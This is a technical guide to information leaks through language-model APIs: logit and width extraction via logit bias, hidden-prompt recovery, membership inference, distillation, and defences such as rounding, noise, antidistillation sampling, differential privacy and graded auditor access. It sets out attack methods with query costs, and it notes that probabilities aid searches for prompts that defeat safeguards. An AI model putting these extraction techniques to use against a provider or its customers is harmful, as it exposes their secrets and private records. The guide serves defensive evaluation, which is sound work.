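7. Ask about dislikes as well as likes, and record the logprob of the relevant word along with the sampled answers.
8. Run the test separately for text, top-20 logprobs and full distributions, using the same prompts. For an unmatched student with a different vocabulary, compare only text, because the two models' logits don't line up.

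For each kind of student, the transfer ratio is how much higher the student trained on the trait data scores than the control, divided by the difference between the teachers' scores.

| Matched student | Unmatched student | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires the trait | Doesn't | Signals specific to the base model; better text filters probably won't help |
| Acquires the trait | Acquires it | Readable hints in the text, or two base models with a common ancestor |
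| Doesn't | Doesn't | No transfer of this trait with this training |
| Doesn't | Acquires it | Readable hints that the matched student's training missed; retune it and repeat |

If both students acquire the trait, the next step is to have a third model paraphrase the data and train the students again on the paraphrased version. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing destroys the signal in subliminal data, so if the trait still passes, it probably depends on the data's meaning, which a better filter could detect.

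## Restricting the returned probabilities and testing the restriction

A provider worried about these leaks can return fewer scores or less precise ones. Every restriction also makes the output less useful to honest customers, and most make an attack harder without preventing it.

### Rounding and shorter lists

Customers would notice rounding least. A rule that accepts answers above 90% confidence works just as well with logprobs rounded to two decimal places. Unfortunately, most attacks also work just as well with rounded values. Rounding barely slowed early extraction attacks on small classifiers, and rounding to one decimal place reduced the accuracy of Shokri's membership attack by at most three points.

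Rounding the returned logprobs may not hide the model's number format. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and logprobs rounded to the nearest 0.01 still show this spacing. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 should hide most of it, but would also make it harder for customers to detect small changes to a model. If the API applies logit bias before rounding, a user can recover the lost digits by raising the bias in tiny steps and noting where the rounded value changes.

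Rounding probabilities removes more information than rounding logprobs. Rounded to two decimal places, the toy model's 0.2% probability for "carrot" becomes zero, while its logprob rounded to one decimal place only changes from −6.17 to −6.2. Much of the evidence about a hidden prompt is in such small probabilities.

Returning fewer probabilities reduces some leaks. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that classifiers could identify an object's colour far better than chance from the top 20 scores, but barely better than chance from the top two. The restriction does little to prevent copying, since Anshumann's student models agreed with their teacher about equally often whether they were trained on the top 12 probabilities or the top 50. Two logprobs are still enough to detect near-ties and send them to a human, but too few for autocomplete or for choosing among many labels. *How to Steer Your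 Adversary* (2022) notes that OpenAI and AI21 already truncated the probabilities they returned.

### Separating logprobs from logit bias

The 2024 extractions combined logprobs with logit bias, so Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding requests that use both. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly stopped users from combining logprobs with an option that repeated the prompt. That combination had returned a logprob for each token of a text the user supplied, which membership tests on language models require.

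Forbidding the combination doesn't close the leak, as these measurements show:

| Attacker sees | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs | Compare four tokens with a reference | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Chosen token | Search one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token | Bias many tokens at once | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Chosen token | The same, with better-balanced biases | 3.7 | 18.0 |

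Biasing many tokens at once works because each answer shows how the chosen token compares with all of them. Suppose a user of the toy model adds 1.5 to "sofa", 2 to "roof" and 5 to "carrot", and the model still picks "mat". The user then knows that "mat" leads "sofa" by at least 1.5, "roof" by at least 2 and "carrot" by at least 5. The best method chooses biases that give every token a similar chance of being picked, because the user learns little from an answer that was easy to predict.

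The first and last rows give the fifteenfold difference mentioned earlier. For the example service, with its top-20 list, the factor is about 70. Attackers can't improve much on 3.7 queries per logit. If logits are independent and evenly spread, and a user can bias 300 tokens at a time, recovering each logit to 18 bits of precision takes at least about 3 queries.

Finlayson and colleagues object to relying on this inefficiency. Once someone has mapped and published the subspace, recovering a new full distribution from the example service takes about 15,000 text-only queries instead of 370,000. The restriction also inconveniences customers who use bias to limit the model to a few labels and then read those labels' probabilities.

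### A block-list in place of logit bias

A block-list lets customers ban words but not promote them or shift the model's style, as some do to imitate fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues say a block-list would prevent their attack, but bans can still reveal probabilities. If the API recalculates its logprobs after a ban, banning "sofa" raises "mat" from 84.2% to 95.0%, and the increase reveals the probability of "sofa". A user could also ban the 20 tokens returned, receive the next 20, and repeat, covering the example service's vocabulary in about 5,000 requests. The provider therefore has to return logprobs that ignore the bans, or allow only a few bans.

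The work on ranking signatures found that, even without logprobs, a user can learn the order of the tokens by repeatedly banning tokens, and can use that order to build an approximate copy of the last layer.

### Rate limits and noise

To find a model's width, an attacker needs at least as many logits per prompt as the width. A provider could therefore cap the logit-bias queries allowed for any one prompt. For a width of 4,096 and a method that gets five logits per query, the cap would be about 819. Carlini and colleagues object that a cap based on the true width would reveal it, and that the provider would have to record everyone's queries and pool them across accounts, which puts customers' privacy at risk.

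Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges each, so the average account would have stayed under a cap of 1,000. Caps also don't stop attacks that need few queries. One answer reveals the number format, and about twenty lists of numbers can reveal a PIN.

Noise has to be the same each time a prompt is repeated. Otherwise a user can send the prompt 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the noise tenfold. Khilar's tests suggest that even fixed noise doesn't hide the model's width, though it makes a stolen copy of the last layer less exact. To hide the width, Carlini and colleagues propose adding extra columns to the last layer and feeding them random numbers. This made GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, look like a model of width 1,024.

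Adding noise to the reported scores makes them less useful to customers. In the toy model, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each logit would put "sofa" ahead of "mat" 8% of the time. If the noise is added only to the reported scores, the generated text stays the same, so the noise doesn't affect attacks that use the text.

### Returning no probabilities

Finlayson and colleagues see problems with all three fixes they consider. Removing logprobs is not enough if logit bias remains available. Removing logit bias would work, since they know of no other way to recover full outputs, but customers need it to block words and control the text.

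The third fix is an architecture whose outputs don't lie in a small subspace, such as a model that writes bytes instead of choosing from a large vocabulary. This requires training a new model, though it would also solve some tokenisation problems. Carlini and colleagues suggest keeping the vocabulary and splitting the last layer in two, with a nonlinear function between the parts. For the example service, the second part would need more than 10 billion weights, compared with 410 million in the current layer.

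Finlayson and colleagues conclude that providers need not change their APIs, because the same access lets customers check which model they are getting. This is reasonable when only the last layer is exposed, since it is of little use to a rival, but less convincing for hidden prompts, because getting full distributions cheaply makes a known attack for recovering them practical.

| Restriction | Last layer | Copying by a student | Training records | Hidden prompt | Use it breaks |
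|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs rounded to 0.01 | Less exact copy | Little effect | Little effect | Unclear | Detecting very small changes |
| Top 5, not top 20 | 4.75 times the queries | Little effect | Little effect for classifiers; fewer usable tokens for language models | 4.75 times the queries per full distribution | Autocomplete, many labels |
| No logprobs with logit bias | 70 times the queries | Little effect | Little effect | 70 times the queries per full distribution | Probabilities of a restricted set of answers |
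| Block-list that logprobs ignore | Approximate copy from rankings | Little effect | Little effect | Full distributions unavailable | Promoting words |
| Rate limits | More accounts needed | More accounts needed | Little effect | Little effect on text attacks | Heavy use |
| Fixed noise on scores | Less exact copy | Text still works | Label-only attacks still work | Text attacks still work | Confidence thresholds |
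| Text only, no logit bias | Closed to the methods above | Slightly less resemblance | Label-only attacks still work | Text attacks still work | Confidence scores, cheapest monitoring |

None of these restrictions stops traits from passing through ordinary text.

### Closing the floating-point channel

If users can still set logit biases, rounding can also reveal the constant that all the logits share. The server can prevent this by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before it adds the biases. The pairs (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) from the earlier example both become (0, −2). With biases of 2 and 4 + 3 × 2⁻²¹, the two tokens score 2 and 2 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ in both cases. FP32 can represent this difference exactly, so the second token scores higher both times and the answer no longer distinguishes the pairs.

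The subtraction has to come before the bias. Chen and Gong compared sets of logits that differed only by a constant, and the chosen token differed in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons. Subtracting before the bias reduced this to zero. Subtracting afterwards, as ordinary softmax code does to avoid overflow, left all 2,578 because the rounding had already happened.

The fix barely affects customers. It changed the chosen token under none of 9,216 random bias settings, but it did under 369 of 3,168 settings deliberately chosen to create a near-tie. The guarantee fails if the server rounded the logits differently at an earlier step. Moving the subtraction ahead of a repetition penalty can also change what the penalty does. The fix hides only the constant, so users can still measure the gaps between logits.

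### Altering outputs to spoil distillation

Some defences return misleading information on purpose. In prediction poisoning, as *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes it, the API returns a weighted average of the true probabilities f(x) and a poisoning distribution η:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α η

The defender chooses η to turn the copy's training updates as far as possible from their proper direction. Suppose the true output is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and η puts all its probability on the last class. With α = 0.3, the API returns (0.63, 0.056, 0.314), so the top answer is still right but the last class now looks far more likely than the second. With α = 0.5, the last class has the highest probability and the customer gets a wrong answer.

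*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports how one defence affected the accuracy of a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy stayed at 91.56% at the weaker of two settings and fell to 89.45% at the stronger. A related defence, which gives wrong answers to inputs unlike the training data, lowered accuracy to 85.14% at its strongest setting. *Model-Guardian* (2025) keeps the top label and alters only the probabilities, which reduced the accuracy of copied models by 19% to 35% across six attacks. But an attacker who knows that the top label is genuine can discard the probabilities and train on labels, as the attack in *Black-Box Dissector* does.

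Protecting text is harder because the defender has to change the words. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student:

1. Find the direction g in the stand-in's weights that most increases its loss on a chosen task, and save a second copy moved slightly in that direction.
2. For each possible next token, calculate how much more probable it is under the worsened copy: Δ = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε.
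3. Add λΔ to the teacher's own score for the token, and sample from the result.

Training a student on a token that the worsened copy favours pushes the student in the harmful direction. If λΔ were 2 for "sofa" and 0 for the other tokens, the toy model would write "sofa" 49% of the time instead of 11%, and the sentence would still make sense.

On maths problems, a teacher with 70% accuracy produced text that left a student worse than before training. Raising the temperature had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The stand-in was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the defender didn't need to know the student's design. However, the method needs two extra model runs per token. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also found that it sometimes made the teacher switch languages in the middle of its reasoning.

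Later tests used more active attackers. Allouah, Koyejo and Haghifam (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, let the student give more weight to the most useful examples, and it recovered much more of the teacher's ability than earlier tests had suggested it could. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, continued the student's training with reinforcement learning, as a real laboratory probably would. They tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student was almost as good as one trained on unaltered text, and better than one trained only with reinforcement learning. The damage to the student lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher was nearly useless.

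Showing only summaries of a model's reasoning was no better at preventing distillation. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand the summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini into full solutions. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on these solutions did about as well as those trained on the real hidden reasoning. The experiments covered only maths and students of at most 3 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a frontier laboratory would gain.

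*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of the reasoning instead, and automatic paraphrasing with DIPPER did not remove the damage. Similarly, according to MeriTalk, US security agencies recommended in a September 2026 advisory that AI companies subtly alter responses when they suspect malicious distillation. Altering only suspicious traffic does not affect most customers, but an honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it.

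### Differential privacy

The defences so far change what the model returns. Differential privacy changes the training, so that no single record can affect the model much. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Anything computed from the finished model has the same guarantee, including its full distributions and any student distilled from it without further use of the records. If δ is negligible, a membership test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can correctly flag at most e^ε times 0.1% of members. That is 0.27% at ε = 1, 2% at ε = 3 and 15% at ε = 5. From ε = 7, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the test at this false-positive rate.

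The usual method of private training limits how far each example can move the weights and adds noise to every update. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that matching an undefended model's accuracy on small photographs required an ε above 100, which makes the privacy guarantee mostly meaningless. Starting from a model pretrained on other data gave the best trade-off, with little loss of accuracy. Private training can still protect most records in practice, as it did in Zhao and Zhang's test with mislabelled photographs.

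PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) adds the noise to votes instead. A hospital with 100,000 records could divide them among 250 teacher models, which vote on the label of each public example. The hospital adds noise to the vote counts and gives the student model the label with the highest noisy count. Changing one record changes at most one teacher's vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 20 therefore gives ε = 2/20 = 0.1 per label.

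This noise reverses a 200-to-50 vote about once in 760 labels and a 135-to-115 vote 28% of the time, so accuracy suffers mainly where the teachers disagree. Each teacher also learns from only 400 records, which may reduce accuracy further. Simply adding the ε for each label gives a total of 2 after 20 labels and 10 after 100, although finer accounting gives a lower total when votes are nearly unanimous. Under simple addition, the hospital could give the student all the noisy counts as a soft label for the same ε.

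Neither method hides the model's construction or its system prompt, and neither protects a fact that appears in many records.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that a defence can work against one kind of attacker and fail against another. A test should therefore fix the attacker first:

1. Write down what the attacker can see, how many accounts and how much money they have, and whether they will train their copy further. Assume they know how the defence works, except for secrets such as a random seed.
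2. Run the best available attack without the defence, and record its success and cost.
3. Retune the attack with the defence switched on. For membership inference, apply the defence to the shadow models too. MemGuard looked perfect because its original test skipped this.
4. Throw away the probabilities and attack with labels or text alone. If an attack that uses probabilities does worse than this, retune it.
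5. Let the attacker combine everything the API permits, including repeated queries, temperature, bias, bans and several accounts. Test the running service as well as a local copy, because the order of its arithmetic can matter.
6. Against distillation, have the attacker paraphrase the text, favour the most useful examples and finish with reinforcement learning. Include a student that gets only the reinforcement learning, and one whose teacher is equally weakened by a higher temperature.
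7. Measure what honest customers lose at the same setting, including accuracy, the reliability of confidence thresholds and the ability to detect a changed model. If the defence applies only to suspicious traffic, count how often it affects honest users.
8. Report how many more queries and dollars the attack needs for the same success, since an attack that needs many times more queries can still be cheap.

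## Deciding who gets which probabilities

Restrictions that suit the general public may be wrong for an auditor or a doctor, so a provider has to decide who gets the probabilities as well as how many to return. Since mid-2025, OpenAI and Google have stopped returning any probabilities from their strongest models.

### What providers return in late 2026

| Provider | Models | Logprobs per position | Logit bias | Date |
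|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | On the older interface only; varies by model | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 with reasoning off, none with it on | Same | November 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3 series | None | None listed | September 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Up to 20 | None listed | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude, through the OpenAI format | None | Ignored | 2026 |
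| DeepSeek | Models on its API | Up to 20 | Unconfirmed | 2026 |
| xAI | At least one model | Some; limit unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 2025 |
| Hosts of open-weight models | Various | Varies; 23% of endpoints on OpenRouter returned some | Varies | 2025 |

Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI lets developers set how much. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from any request unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they never return logprobs. The other three models in the guide do offer it, which implies that they return logprobs when reasoning is off. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2.

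The limit of 20 also appears in *Create a model response*, OpenAI's reference page for its newer interface, which has no logit bias setting. OpenAI still lists logit bias for the older interface, and the guide doesn't list it as unsupported. A customer would have to test whether logit bias works on Astra.

In December 2025, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still listed an option to return 1 to 20 logprobs. By September 2026, the Japanese version of the page, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, had no section on them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer called J_Kvt asked whether the missing support was a bug. Someone who appears to be Google staff replied that it was intended for all 3.X models.

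The DeepSeek and xAI rows have the weakest evidence because they rely on researchers' use of the services, not the companies' documentation. Hosts of open-weight models differ in which probabilities they return, partly because they run different software. vLLM can return probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while Hugging Face's serving program normally returns them for only the top few tokens, according to a forum answer in *Add scores output from TGI*. Membership tests need scores for the prompt's tokens, which Hugging Face's program provides only if the host turns this on at launch.

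The same model can also behave differently on two interfaces. According to users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, Gemini 2.5 stopped returning logprobs on Google's developer API around 24 October 2025 but kept returning them through Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. By April 2026, users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had also lost them on Vertex for the newer models. OpenAI's customers reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that GPT-5.2 returned one top logprob per position but gave a server error when they asked for two. Anyone who depends on logprobs would benefit from testing the exact model, interface and settings they plan to use.

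### Documented reasons and guesses

The best-documented reason for any of these restrictions is the 2024 extractions, after which Google and OpenAI limited requests that combined logit bias with logprobs. Those extractions don't explain why the newest models return no logprobs at all. The September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support them but gives no reason. The error message quoted by one OpenAI customer, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", doesn't give one either.

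Everything else is a guess. One user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* suspected that OpenAI wanted to hide information about special tokens. Preventing distillation is another plausible motive, since Anthropic gives that reason for summarising Claude's reasoning.

Companies may also have a technical reason to withhold logprobs from reasoning models. After a model has reasoned its way to an answer, the answer's logprob measures the model's confidence given that reasoning, rather than how often it would reach the same answer. Suppose a reasoning model completes the cat sentence, and its hidden reasoning settles on "mat" in 70% of runs and "sofa" in 30%. In each run it then gives the word it settled on a probability of 99%. Every response would show 99% confidence, even though the answer varies between runs. That number would badly mislead customers who used it as a confidence score,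 so a company might reasonably stop returning it. No company in the table has given this as its reason.

### The case for withholding

Providers can't take back probabilities they have already returned, and later research may find new uses for them. A customer who saved sets of 20 logprobs from gpt-4o in 2024 could use them today to find the model's number format, with a method published since then. Testing only today's attacks therefore understates the risk. Probabilities can also help automated searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

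A provider can also meet some of the demand for probabilities in other ways. OpenAI added moderation scores to its main interfaces in June 2026, and in October it released a Decisions API, which turns text and images into typed answers and now takes up to 400 questions per request. This API can replace a classifier that a customer built from logprobs and logit bias, although the changelog doesn't list probabilities among the API's outputs.

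The claim that few customers need logprobs is harder to assess because no provider has published usage figures. The forum threads show that some customers do. One used logprobs to judge the reliability of answers based on retrieved documents, but had to remove them after switching to gpt-5-mini. A provider can settle the question for its own service by counting the customers who request logprobs and asking a sample of them why.

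Withholding probabilities also raises costs for honest customers. Someone who accepts answers only above 90% confidence would have to ask each question many times to estimate that confidence. Even with 100 repetitions, a true rate of 90% could be measured as anywhere from about 84% to 96%. Few businesses would pay for 100 calls to check one classification, but a laboratory that has already collected millions of exchanges through fake accounts might.

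### The case for publishing

The most serious leaks, including copying and the recovery of PINs, also happen through text. If withholding probabilities doesn't prevent any of them, it takes a useful tool away from honest customers and adds little security.

Google argued for using logprobs in July 2025. Dong tested the check on retrieved documents with a fictional collection. The average logprob was higher when the system had retrieved the right documents than when it had retrieved the wrong ones or none. This is a small demonstration, and a model can be confident in a false answer, but the check costs nothing extra to run. Google Cloud also recommended logprobs for debugging and for analysing a model's confidence.

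The best argument for publishing probabilities is that providers have a conflict of interest. A company that quietly replaces a model with a cheaper one benefits if customers can't detect the change, and it also decides what customers can see. Neither of the two cheapest monitoring methods described earlier is available for GPT-6 Astra, because one needs logprobs and the other needs a temperature near zero and a visible first token. Customers have to compare longer written answers instead, which costs more and misses small changes.

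Text leaks information about prompts too, but it can leak less than full distributions do. In the tests on hidden code prompts, inverters recovered more than three times as many prompts from full distributions as from text. The argument that text leaks too is therefore weakest for full distributions and strongest for short lists of logprobs, which reveal much less about a prompt.

### The case for grading access

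A provider could instead give the public only text, identified customers a short list of probabilities, and auditors full distributions under contract. The people with the best reasons to see the probabilities would get them, and the provider would know whom to ask if something went wrong.

Companies already restrict access to whole models in this way. OpenAI's Daybreak security programme has one tier for most defensive work and another, which requires separate approval, for tasks such as penetration testing. OpenAI also offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model, only to approved organisations. Google once set a separate daily limit on requests with logprobs, and one user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached it after three calls. None of these arrangements gives trusted users extra probabilities, but they show that a provider can run the necessary checks and limits.

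| Who | What they get | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Text | Ordinary rate limits |
| Identified customers | Top-20 logprobs, unaffected by logit bias | Verified identity, stated purpose, daily limit |
| Auditors | Full distributions | Contract, fixed model version, secure storage, deletion date |

Identity checks can fail, as the thousands of fraudulent accounts at Anthropic show, and an approved customer can pass the data on. Approval also takes time, which is a bigger burden for a student than for a bank. Worst of all, the provider would choose who gets to check its work. It can limit that problem by publishing its criteria, answering applications by a fixed deadline and letting an outside body decide which auditors to approve.

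Auditors also need to know that they are testing the model the public uses, because a special endpoint that returns full distributions could run a different one. They can send the same prompts to the public service from ordinary accounts and check whether words appear in its responses as often as the endpoint's distributions predict.

For most commercial language models, graded access is the best of the three. It gives customers the short lists that are most useful to them and reserves full distributions, which leak the most, for people bound by a contract. It would work badly if the middle tier were so hard to join that only large companies got in.

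### What auditors need and what rules require

Full distributions may not be enough for an audit. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. With the model's weights, internal activations and gradients, auditors can run stronger attacks, study how the model arrives at an answer, and fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also recommend access to training data, documentation and internal test results. They ask auditors to state what access they had, because finding no problems means little if the tests were weak.

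Findings in earlier sections support this argument. Weights revealed planted traits more reliably than logprobs did, and a sound membership test needs records that only the owner can hold out. But access to weights increases the risk of theft. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the company's premises.

European rules give some support to requests for deeper access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an API or other technical means, including its source code, but it doesn't mention logits.

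The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, commits signatories to giving evaluation teams adequate access to the model. It appears to list logits, activations and gradients among the kinds of access that may be appropriate, but anyone drafting a contract would need to check the current wording. Even if the chapter lists logits, a company could still refuse them for a particular test by arguing that they aren't appropriate. The chapter covers only models with systemic risk, which excludes a typical hospital classifier.

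An audit contract should therefore specify the access itself:

- The full logits at every position, before the server applies temperature, logit bias or filters.
- The exact model version, number format and system prompt.
- The number of queries, and whether the auditor may fine-tune the model.
- The auditor's right to publish the results and describe the access behind them.

### The decision for the example service

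Suppose the example service offers top-20 logprobs and logit bias to everyone, and its logprobs reflect the bias. Its model was not trained on private customer records. Business customers write their own system prompts, which they want to keep secret from competitors.

The risk of rivals copying the model isn't a good reason to remove the logprobs, because rivals can train on its text anyway. The service would do better to look for groups of accounts that send unusually large numbers of similar requests.

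Protecting hidden prompts is a better reason to change the service. When logprobs reflect the logit bias, an attacker needs far fewer queries to collect the full distributions that an inverter uses to recover a prompt. The service could prevent this by computing logprobs before adding the bias. It could go further by replacing logit bias with a short block-list that doesn't affect the logprobs, and letting customers who need to promote certain words apply for the full setting. It should also tell customers to keep passwords out of their prompts.

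Without logit bias, users could no longer choose which tokens appear in the list, so shortening it from 20 tokens to 5 would add little protection. Many customers sort text into more than five categories and need the longer list, so the service should keep 20 for identified customers.

Many APIs also let a customer restrict the answer to a list, such as "Positive", "Negative" and "Neutral" in Dong's restaurant example, and this setting could expose the same information. If the service returned logprobs for every token on the list, a user could submit 20 tokens at a time and cover the whole vocabulary, just as with logit bias. The service should compute logprobs before it applies the list, and leave out any token outside the original top 20. In Dong's example, the three probabilities add up to 99%, which suggests that Google didn't rescale them to fit the list.

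If the service began to fine-tune models on its customers' private documents, it would need to run the membership tests before offering logprobs from those models, and it might have to withhold them.

### The decision for a hospital classifier

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its cancer patients' records to predict whether a treatment will work. Anyone who finds out that a person's record was in the training data then knows that the person had been diagnosed with cancer.

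The doctors need the probabilities because two patients might both get the label "unlikely to respond" when one has a 5% chance of responding and the other has a 45% chance. A doctor might well offer the treatment to the second patient but not the first, so someone could miss out on a useful treatment if doctors saw only the labels.

An outsider could use the same number to expose a patient. Suppose an insurer holds detailed records on 50,000 customers, 500 of whom were in the training data. It sends each record to the classifier once and runs the likelihood-ratio test at a threshold that flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members. The test would flag about 25 members and 50 non-members. A flagged customer would therefore have about a 33% chance of having been in the training data, compared with 1% for a customer picked at random.

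Restrictions that work for a language model do little here. The test uses only the probability of the correct answer, so shortening the list of returned probabilities doesn't help. Rate limits don't protect a particular patient, because the insurer needs only one query per person. If the model returned only labels, the insurer would need thousands of queries per record for the stronger attacks, which could still work, at least on average.

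Differentially private training limits what the model itself can leak about its training data. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the insurer's test could flag only one or two of the 500 members at the same threshold, and at most about 3% of the customers it flagged would be members. Predictions may become less accurate, so the hospital should measure how many treatment decisions would change before it chooses ε.

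The hospital should give doctors calibrated probabilities, rounded to the nearest percent, for patients in their care. The software should take each record directly from the hospital's system, so that a user can't submit the altered copies that the stronger label-only attacks require. The hospital shouldn't offer a public endpoint or release soft labels. An auditor can work on the premises with the full probabilities and a random set of held-out records, and take away only summary results.

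| | Example service | Hospital classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers most from a leak | The provider and its business customers | Patients |
| Queries for a typical attack | 20 replies for a PIN, millions for a copy | One per patient |
| Best protection | No secrets in prompts; logprobs that ignore bias | Private training; no outside access |
| Who gets probabilities | Identified customers | Treating doctors |

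The two answers differ mainly because different people bear the risk. A company can accept some risk to its own trade secrets in return for happier customers, but a hospital can't accept a risk to privacy on its patients' behalf. The person who benefits from a prediction is usually not the one whose record might leak.

### What to record and when to review it

Whoever makes the decision should record enough for someone else to repeat the tests and challenge the reasoning:

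- The model version, the interface, and what each returns with reasoning on and off. Test this on the running service.
- Whether the server computes logprobs before or after logit bias, bans and lists of allowed answers.
- Who gets each level of access, for what purpose, and how many of them use it.
- The strongest attack tried, its success rate and its cost in queries and dollars.
- The reasons for the decision, including any commercial interest in it.
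- What each auditor may see, and when that access ends.

A provider should review the decision before releasing a new model, fine-tuning on new data, changing the serving software or adding a setting that affects which tokens can appear. It should also do so when researchers publish a new attack or the number of requests with logprobs rises sharply. Otherwise, a review every six months is reasonable. A yearly review would have been too slow for Google's customers, who lost logprobs on the newest models within nine months of the company promoting the feature.

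If a provider decides after a review to withdraw probabilities, it should give customers a date and a replacement in advance. Users who lost them on Gemini 2.5 found no announcement, and code that had worked the day before returned an error.
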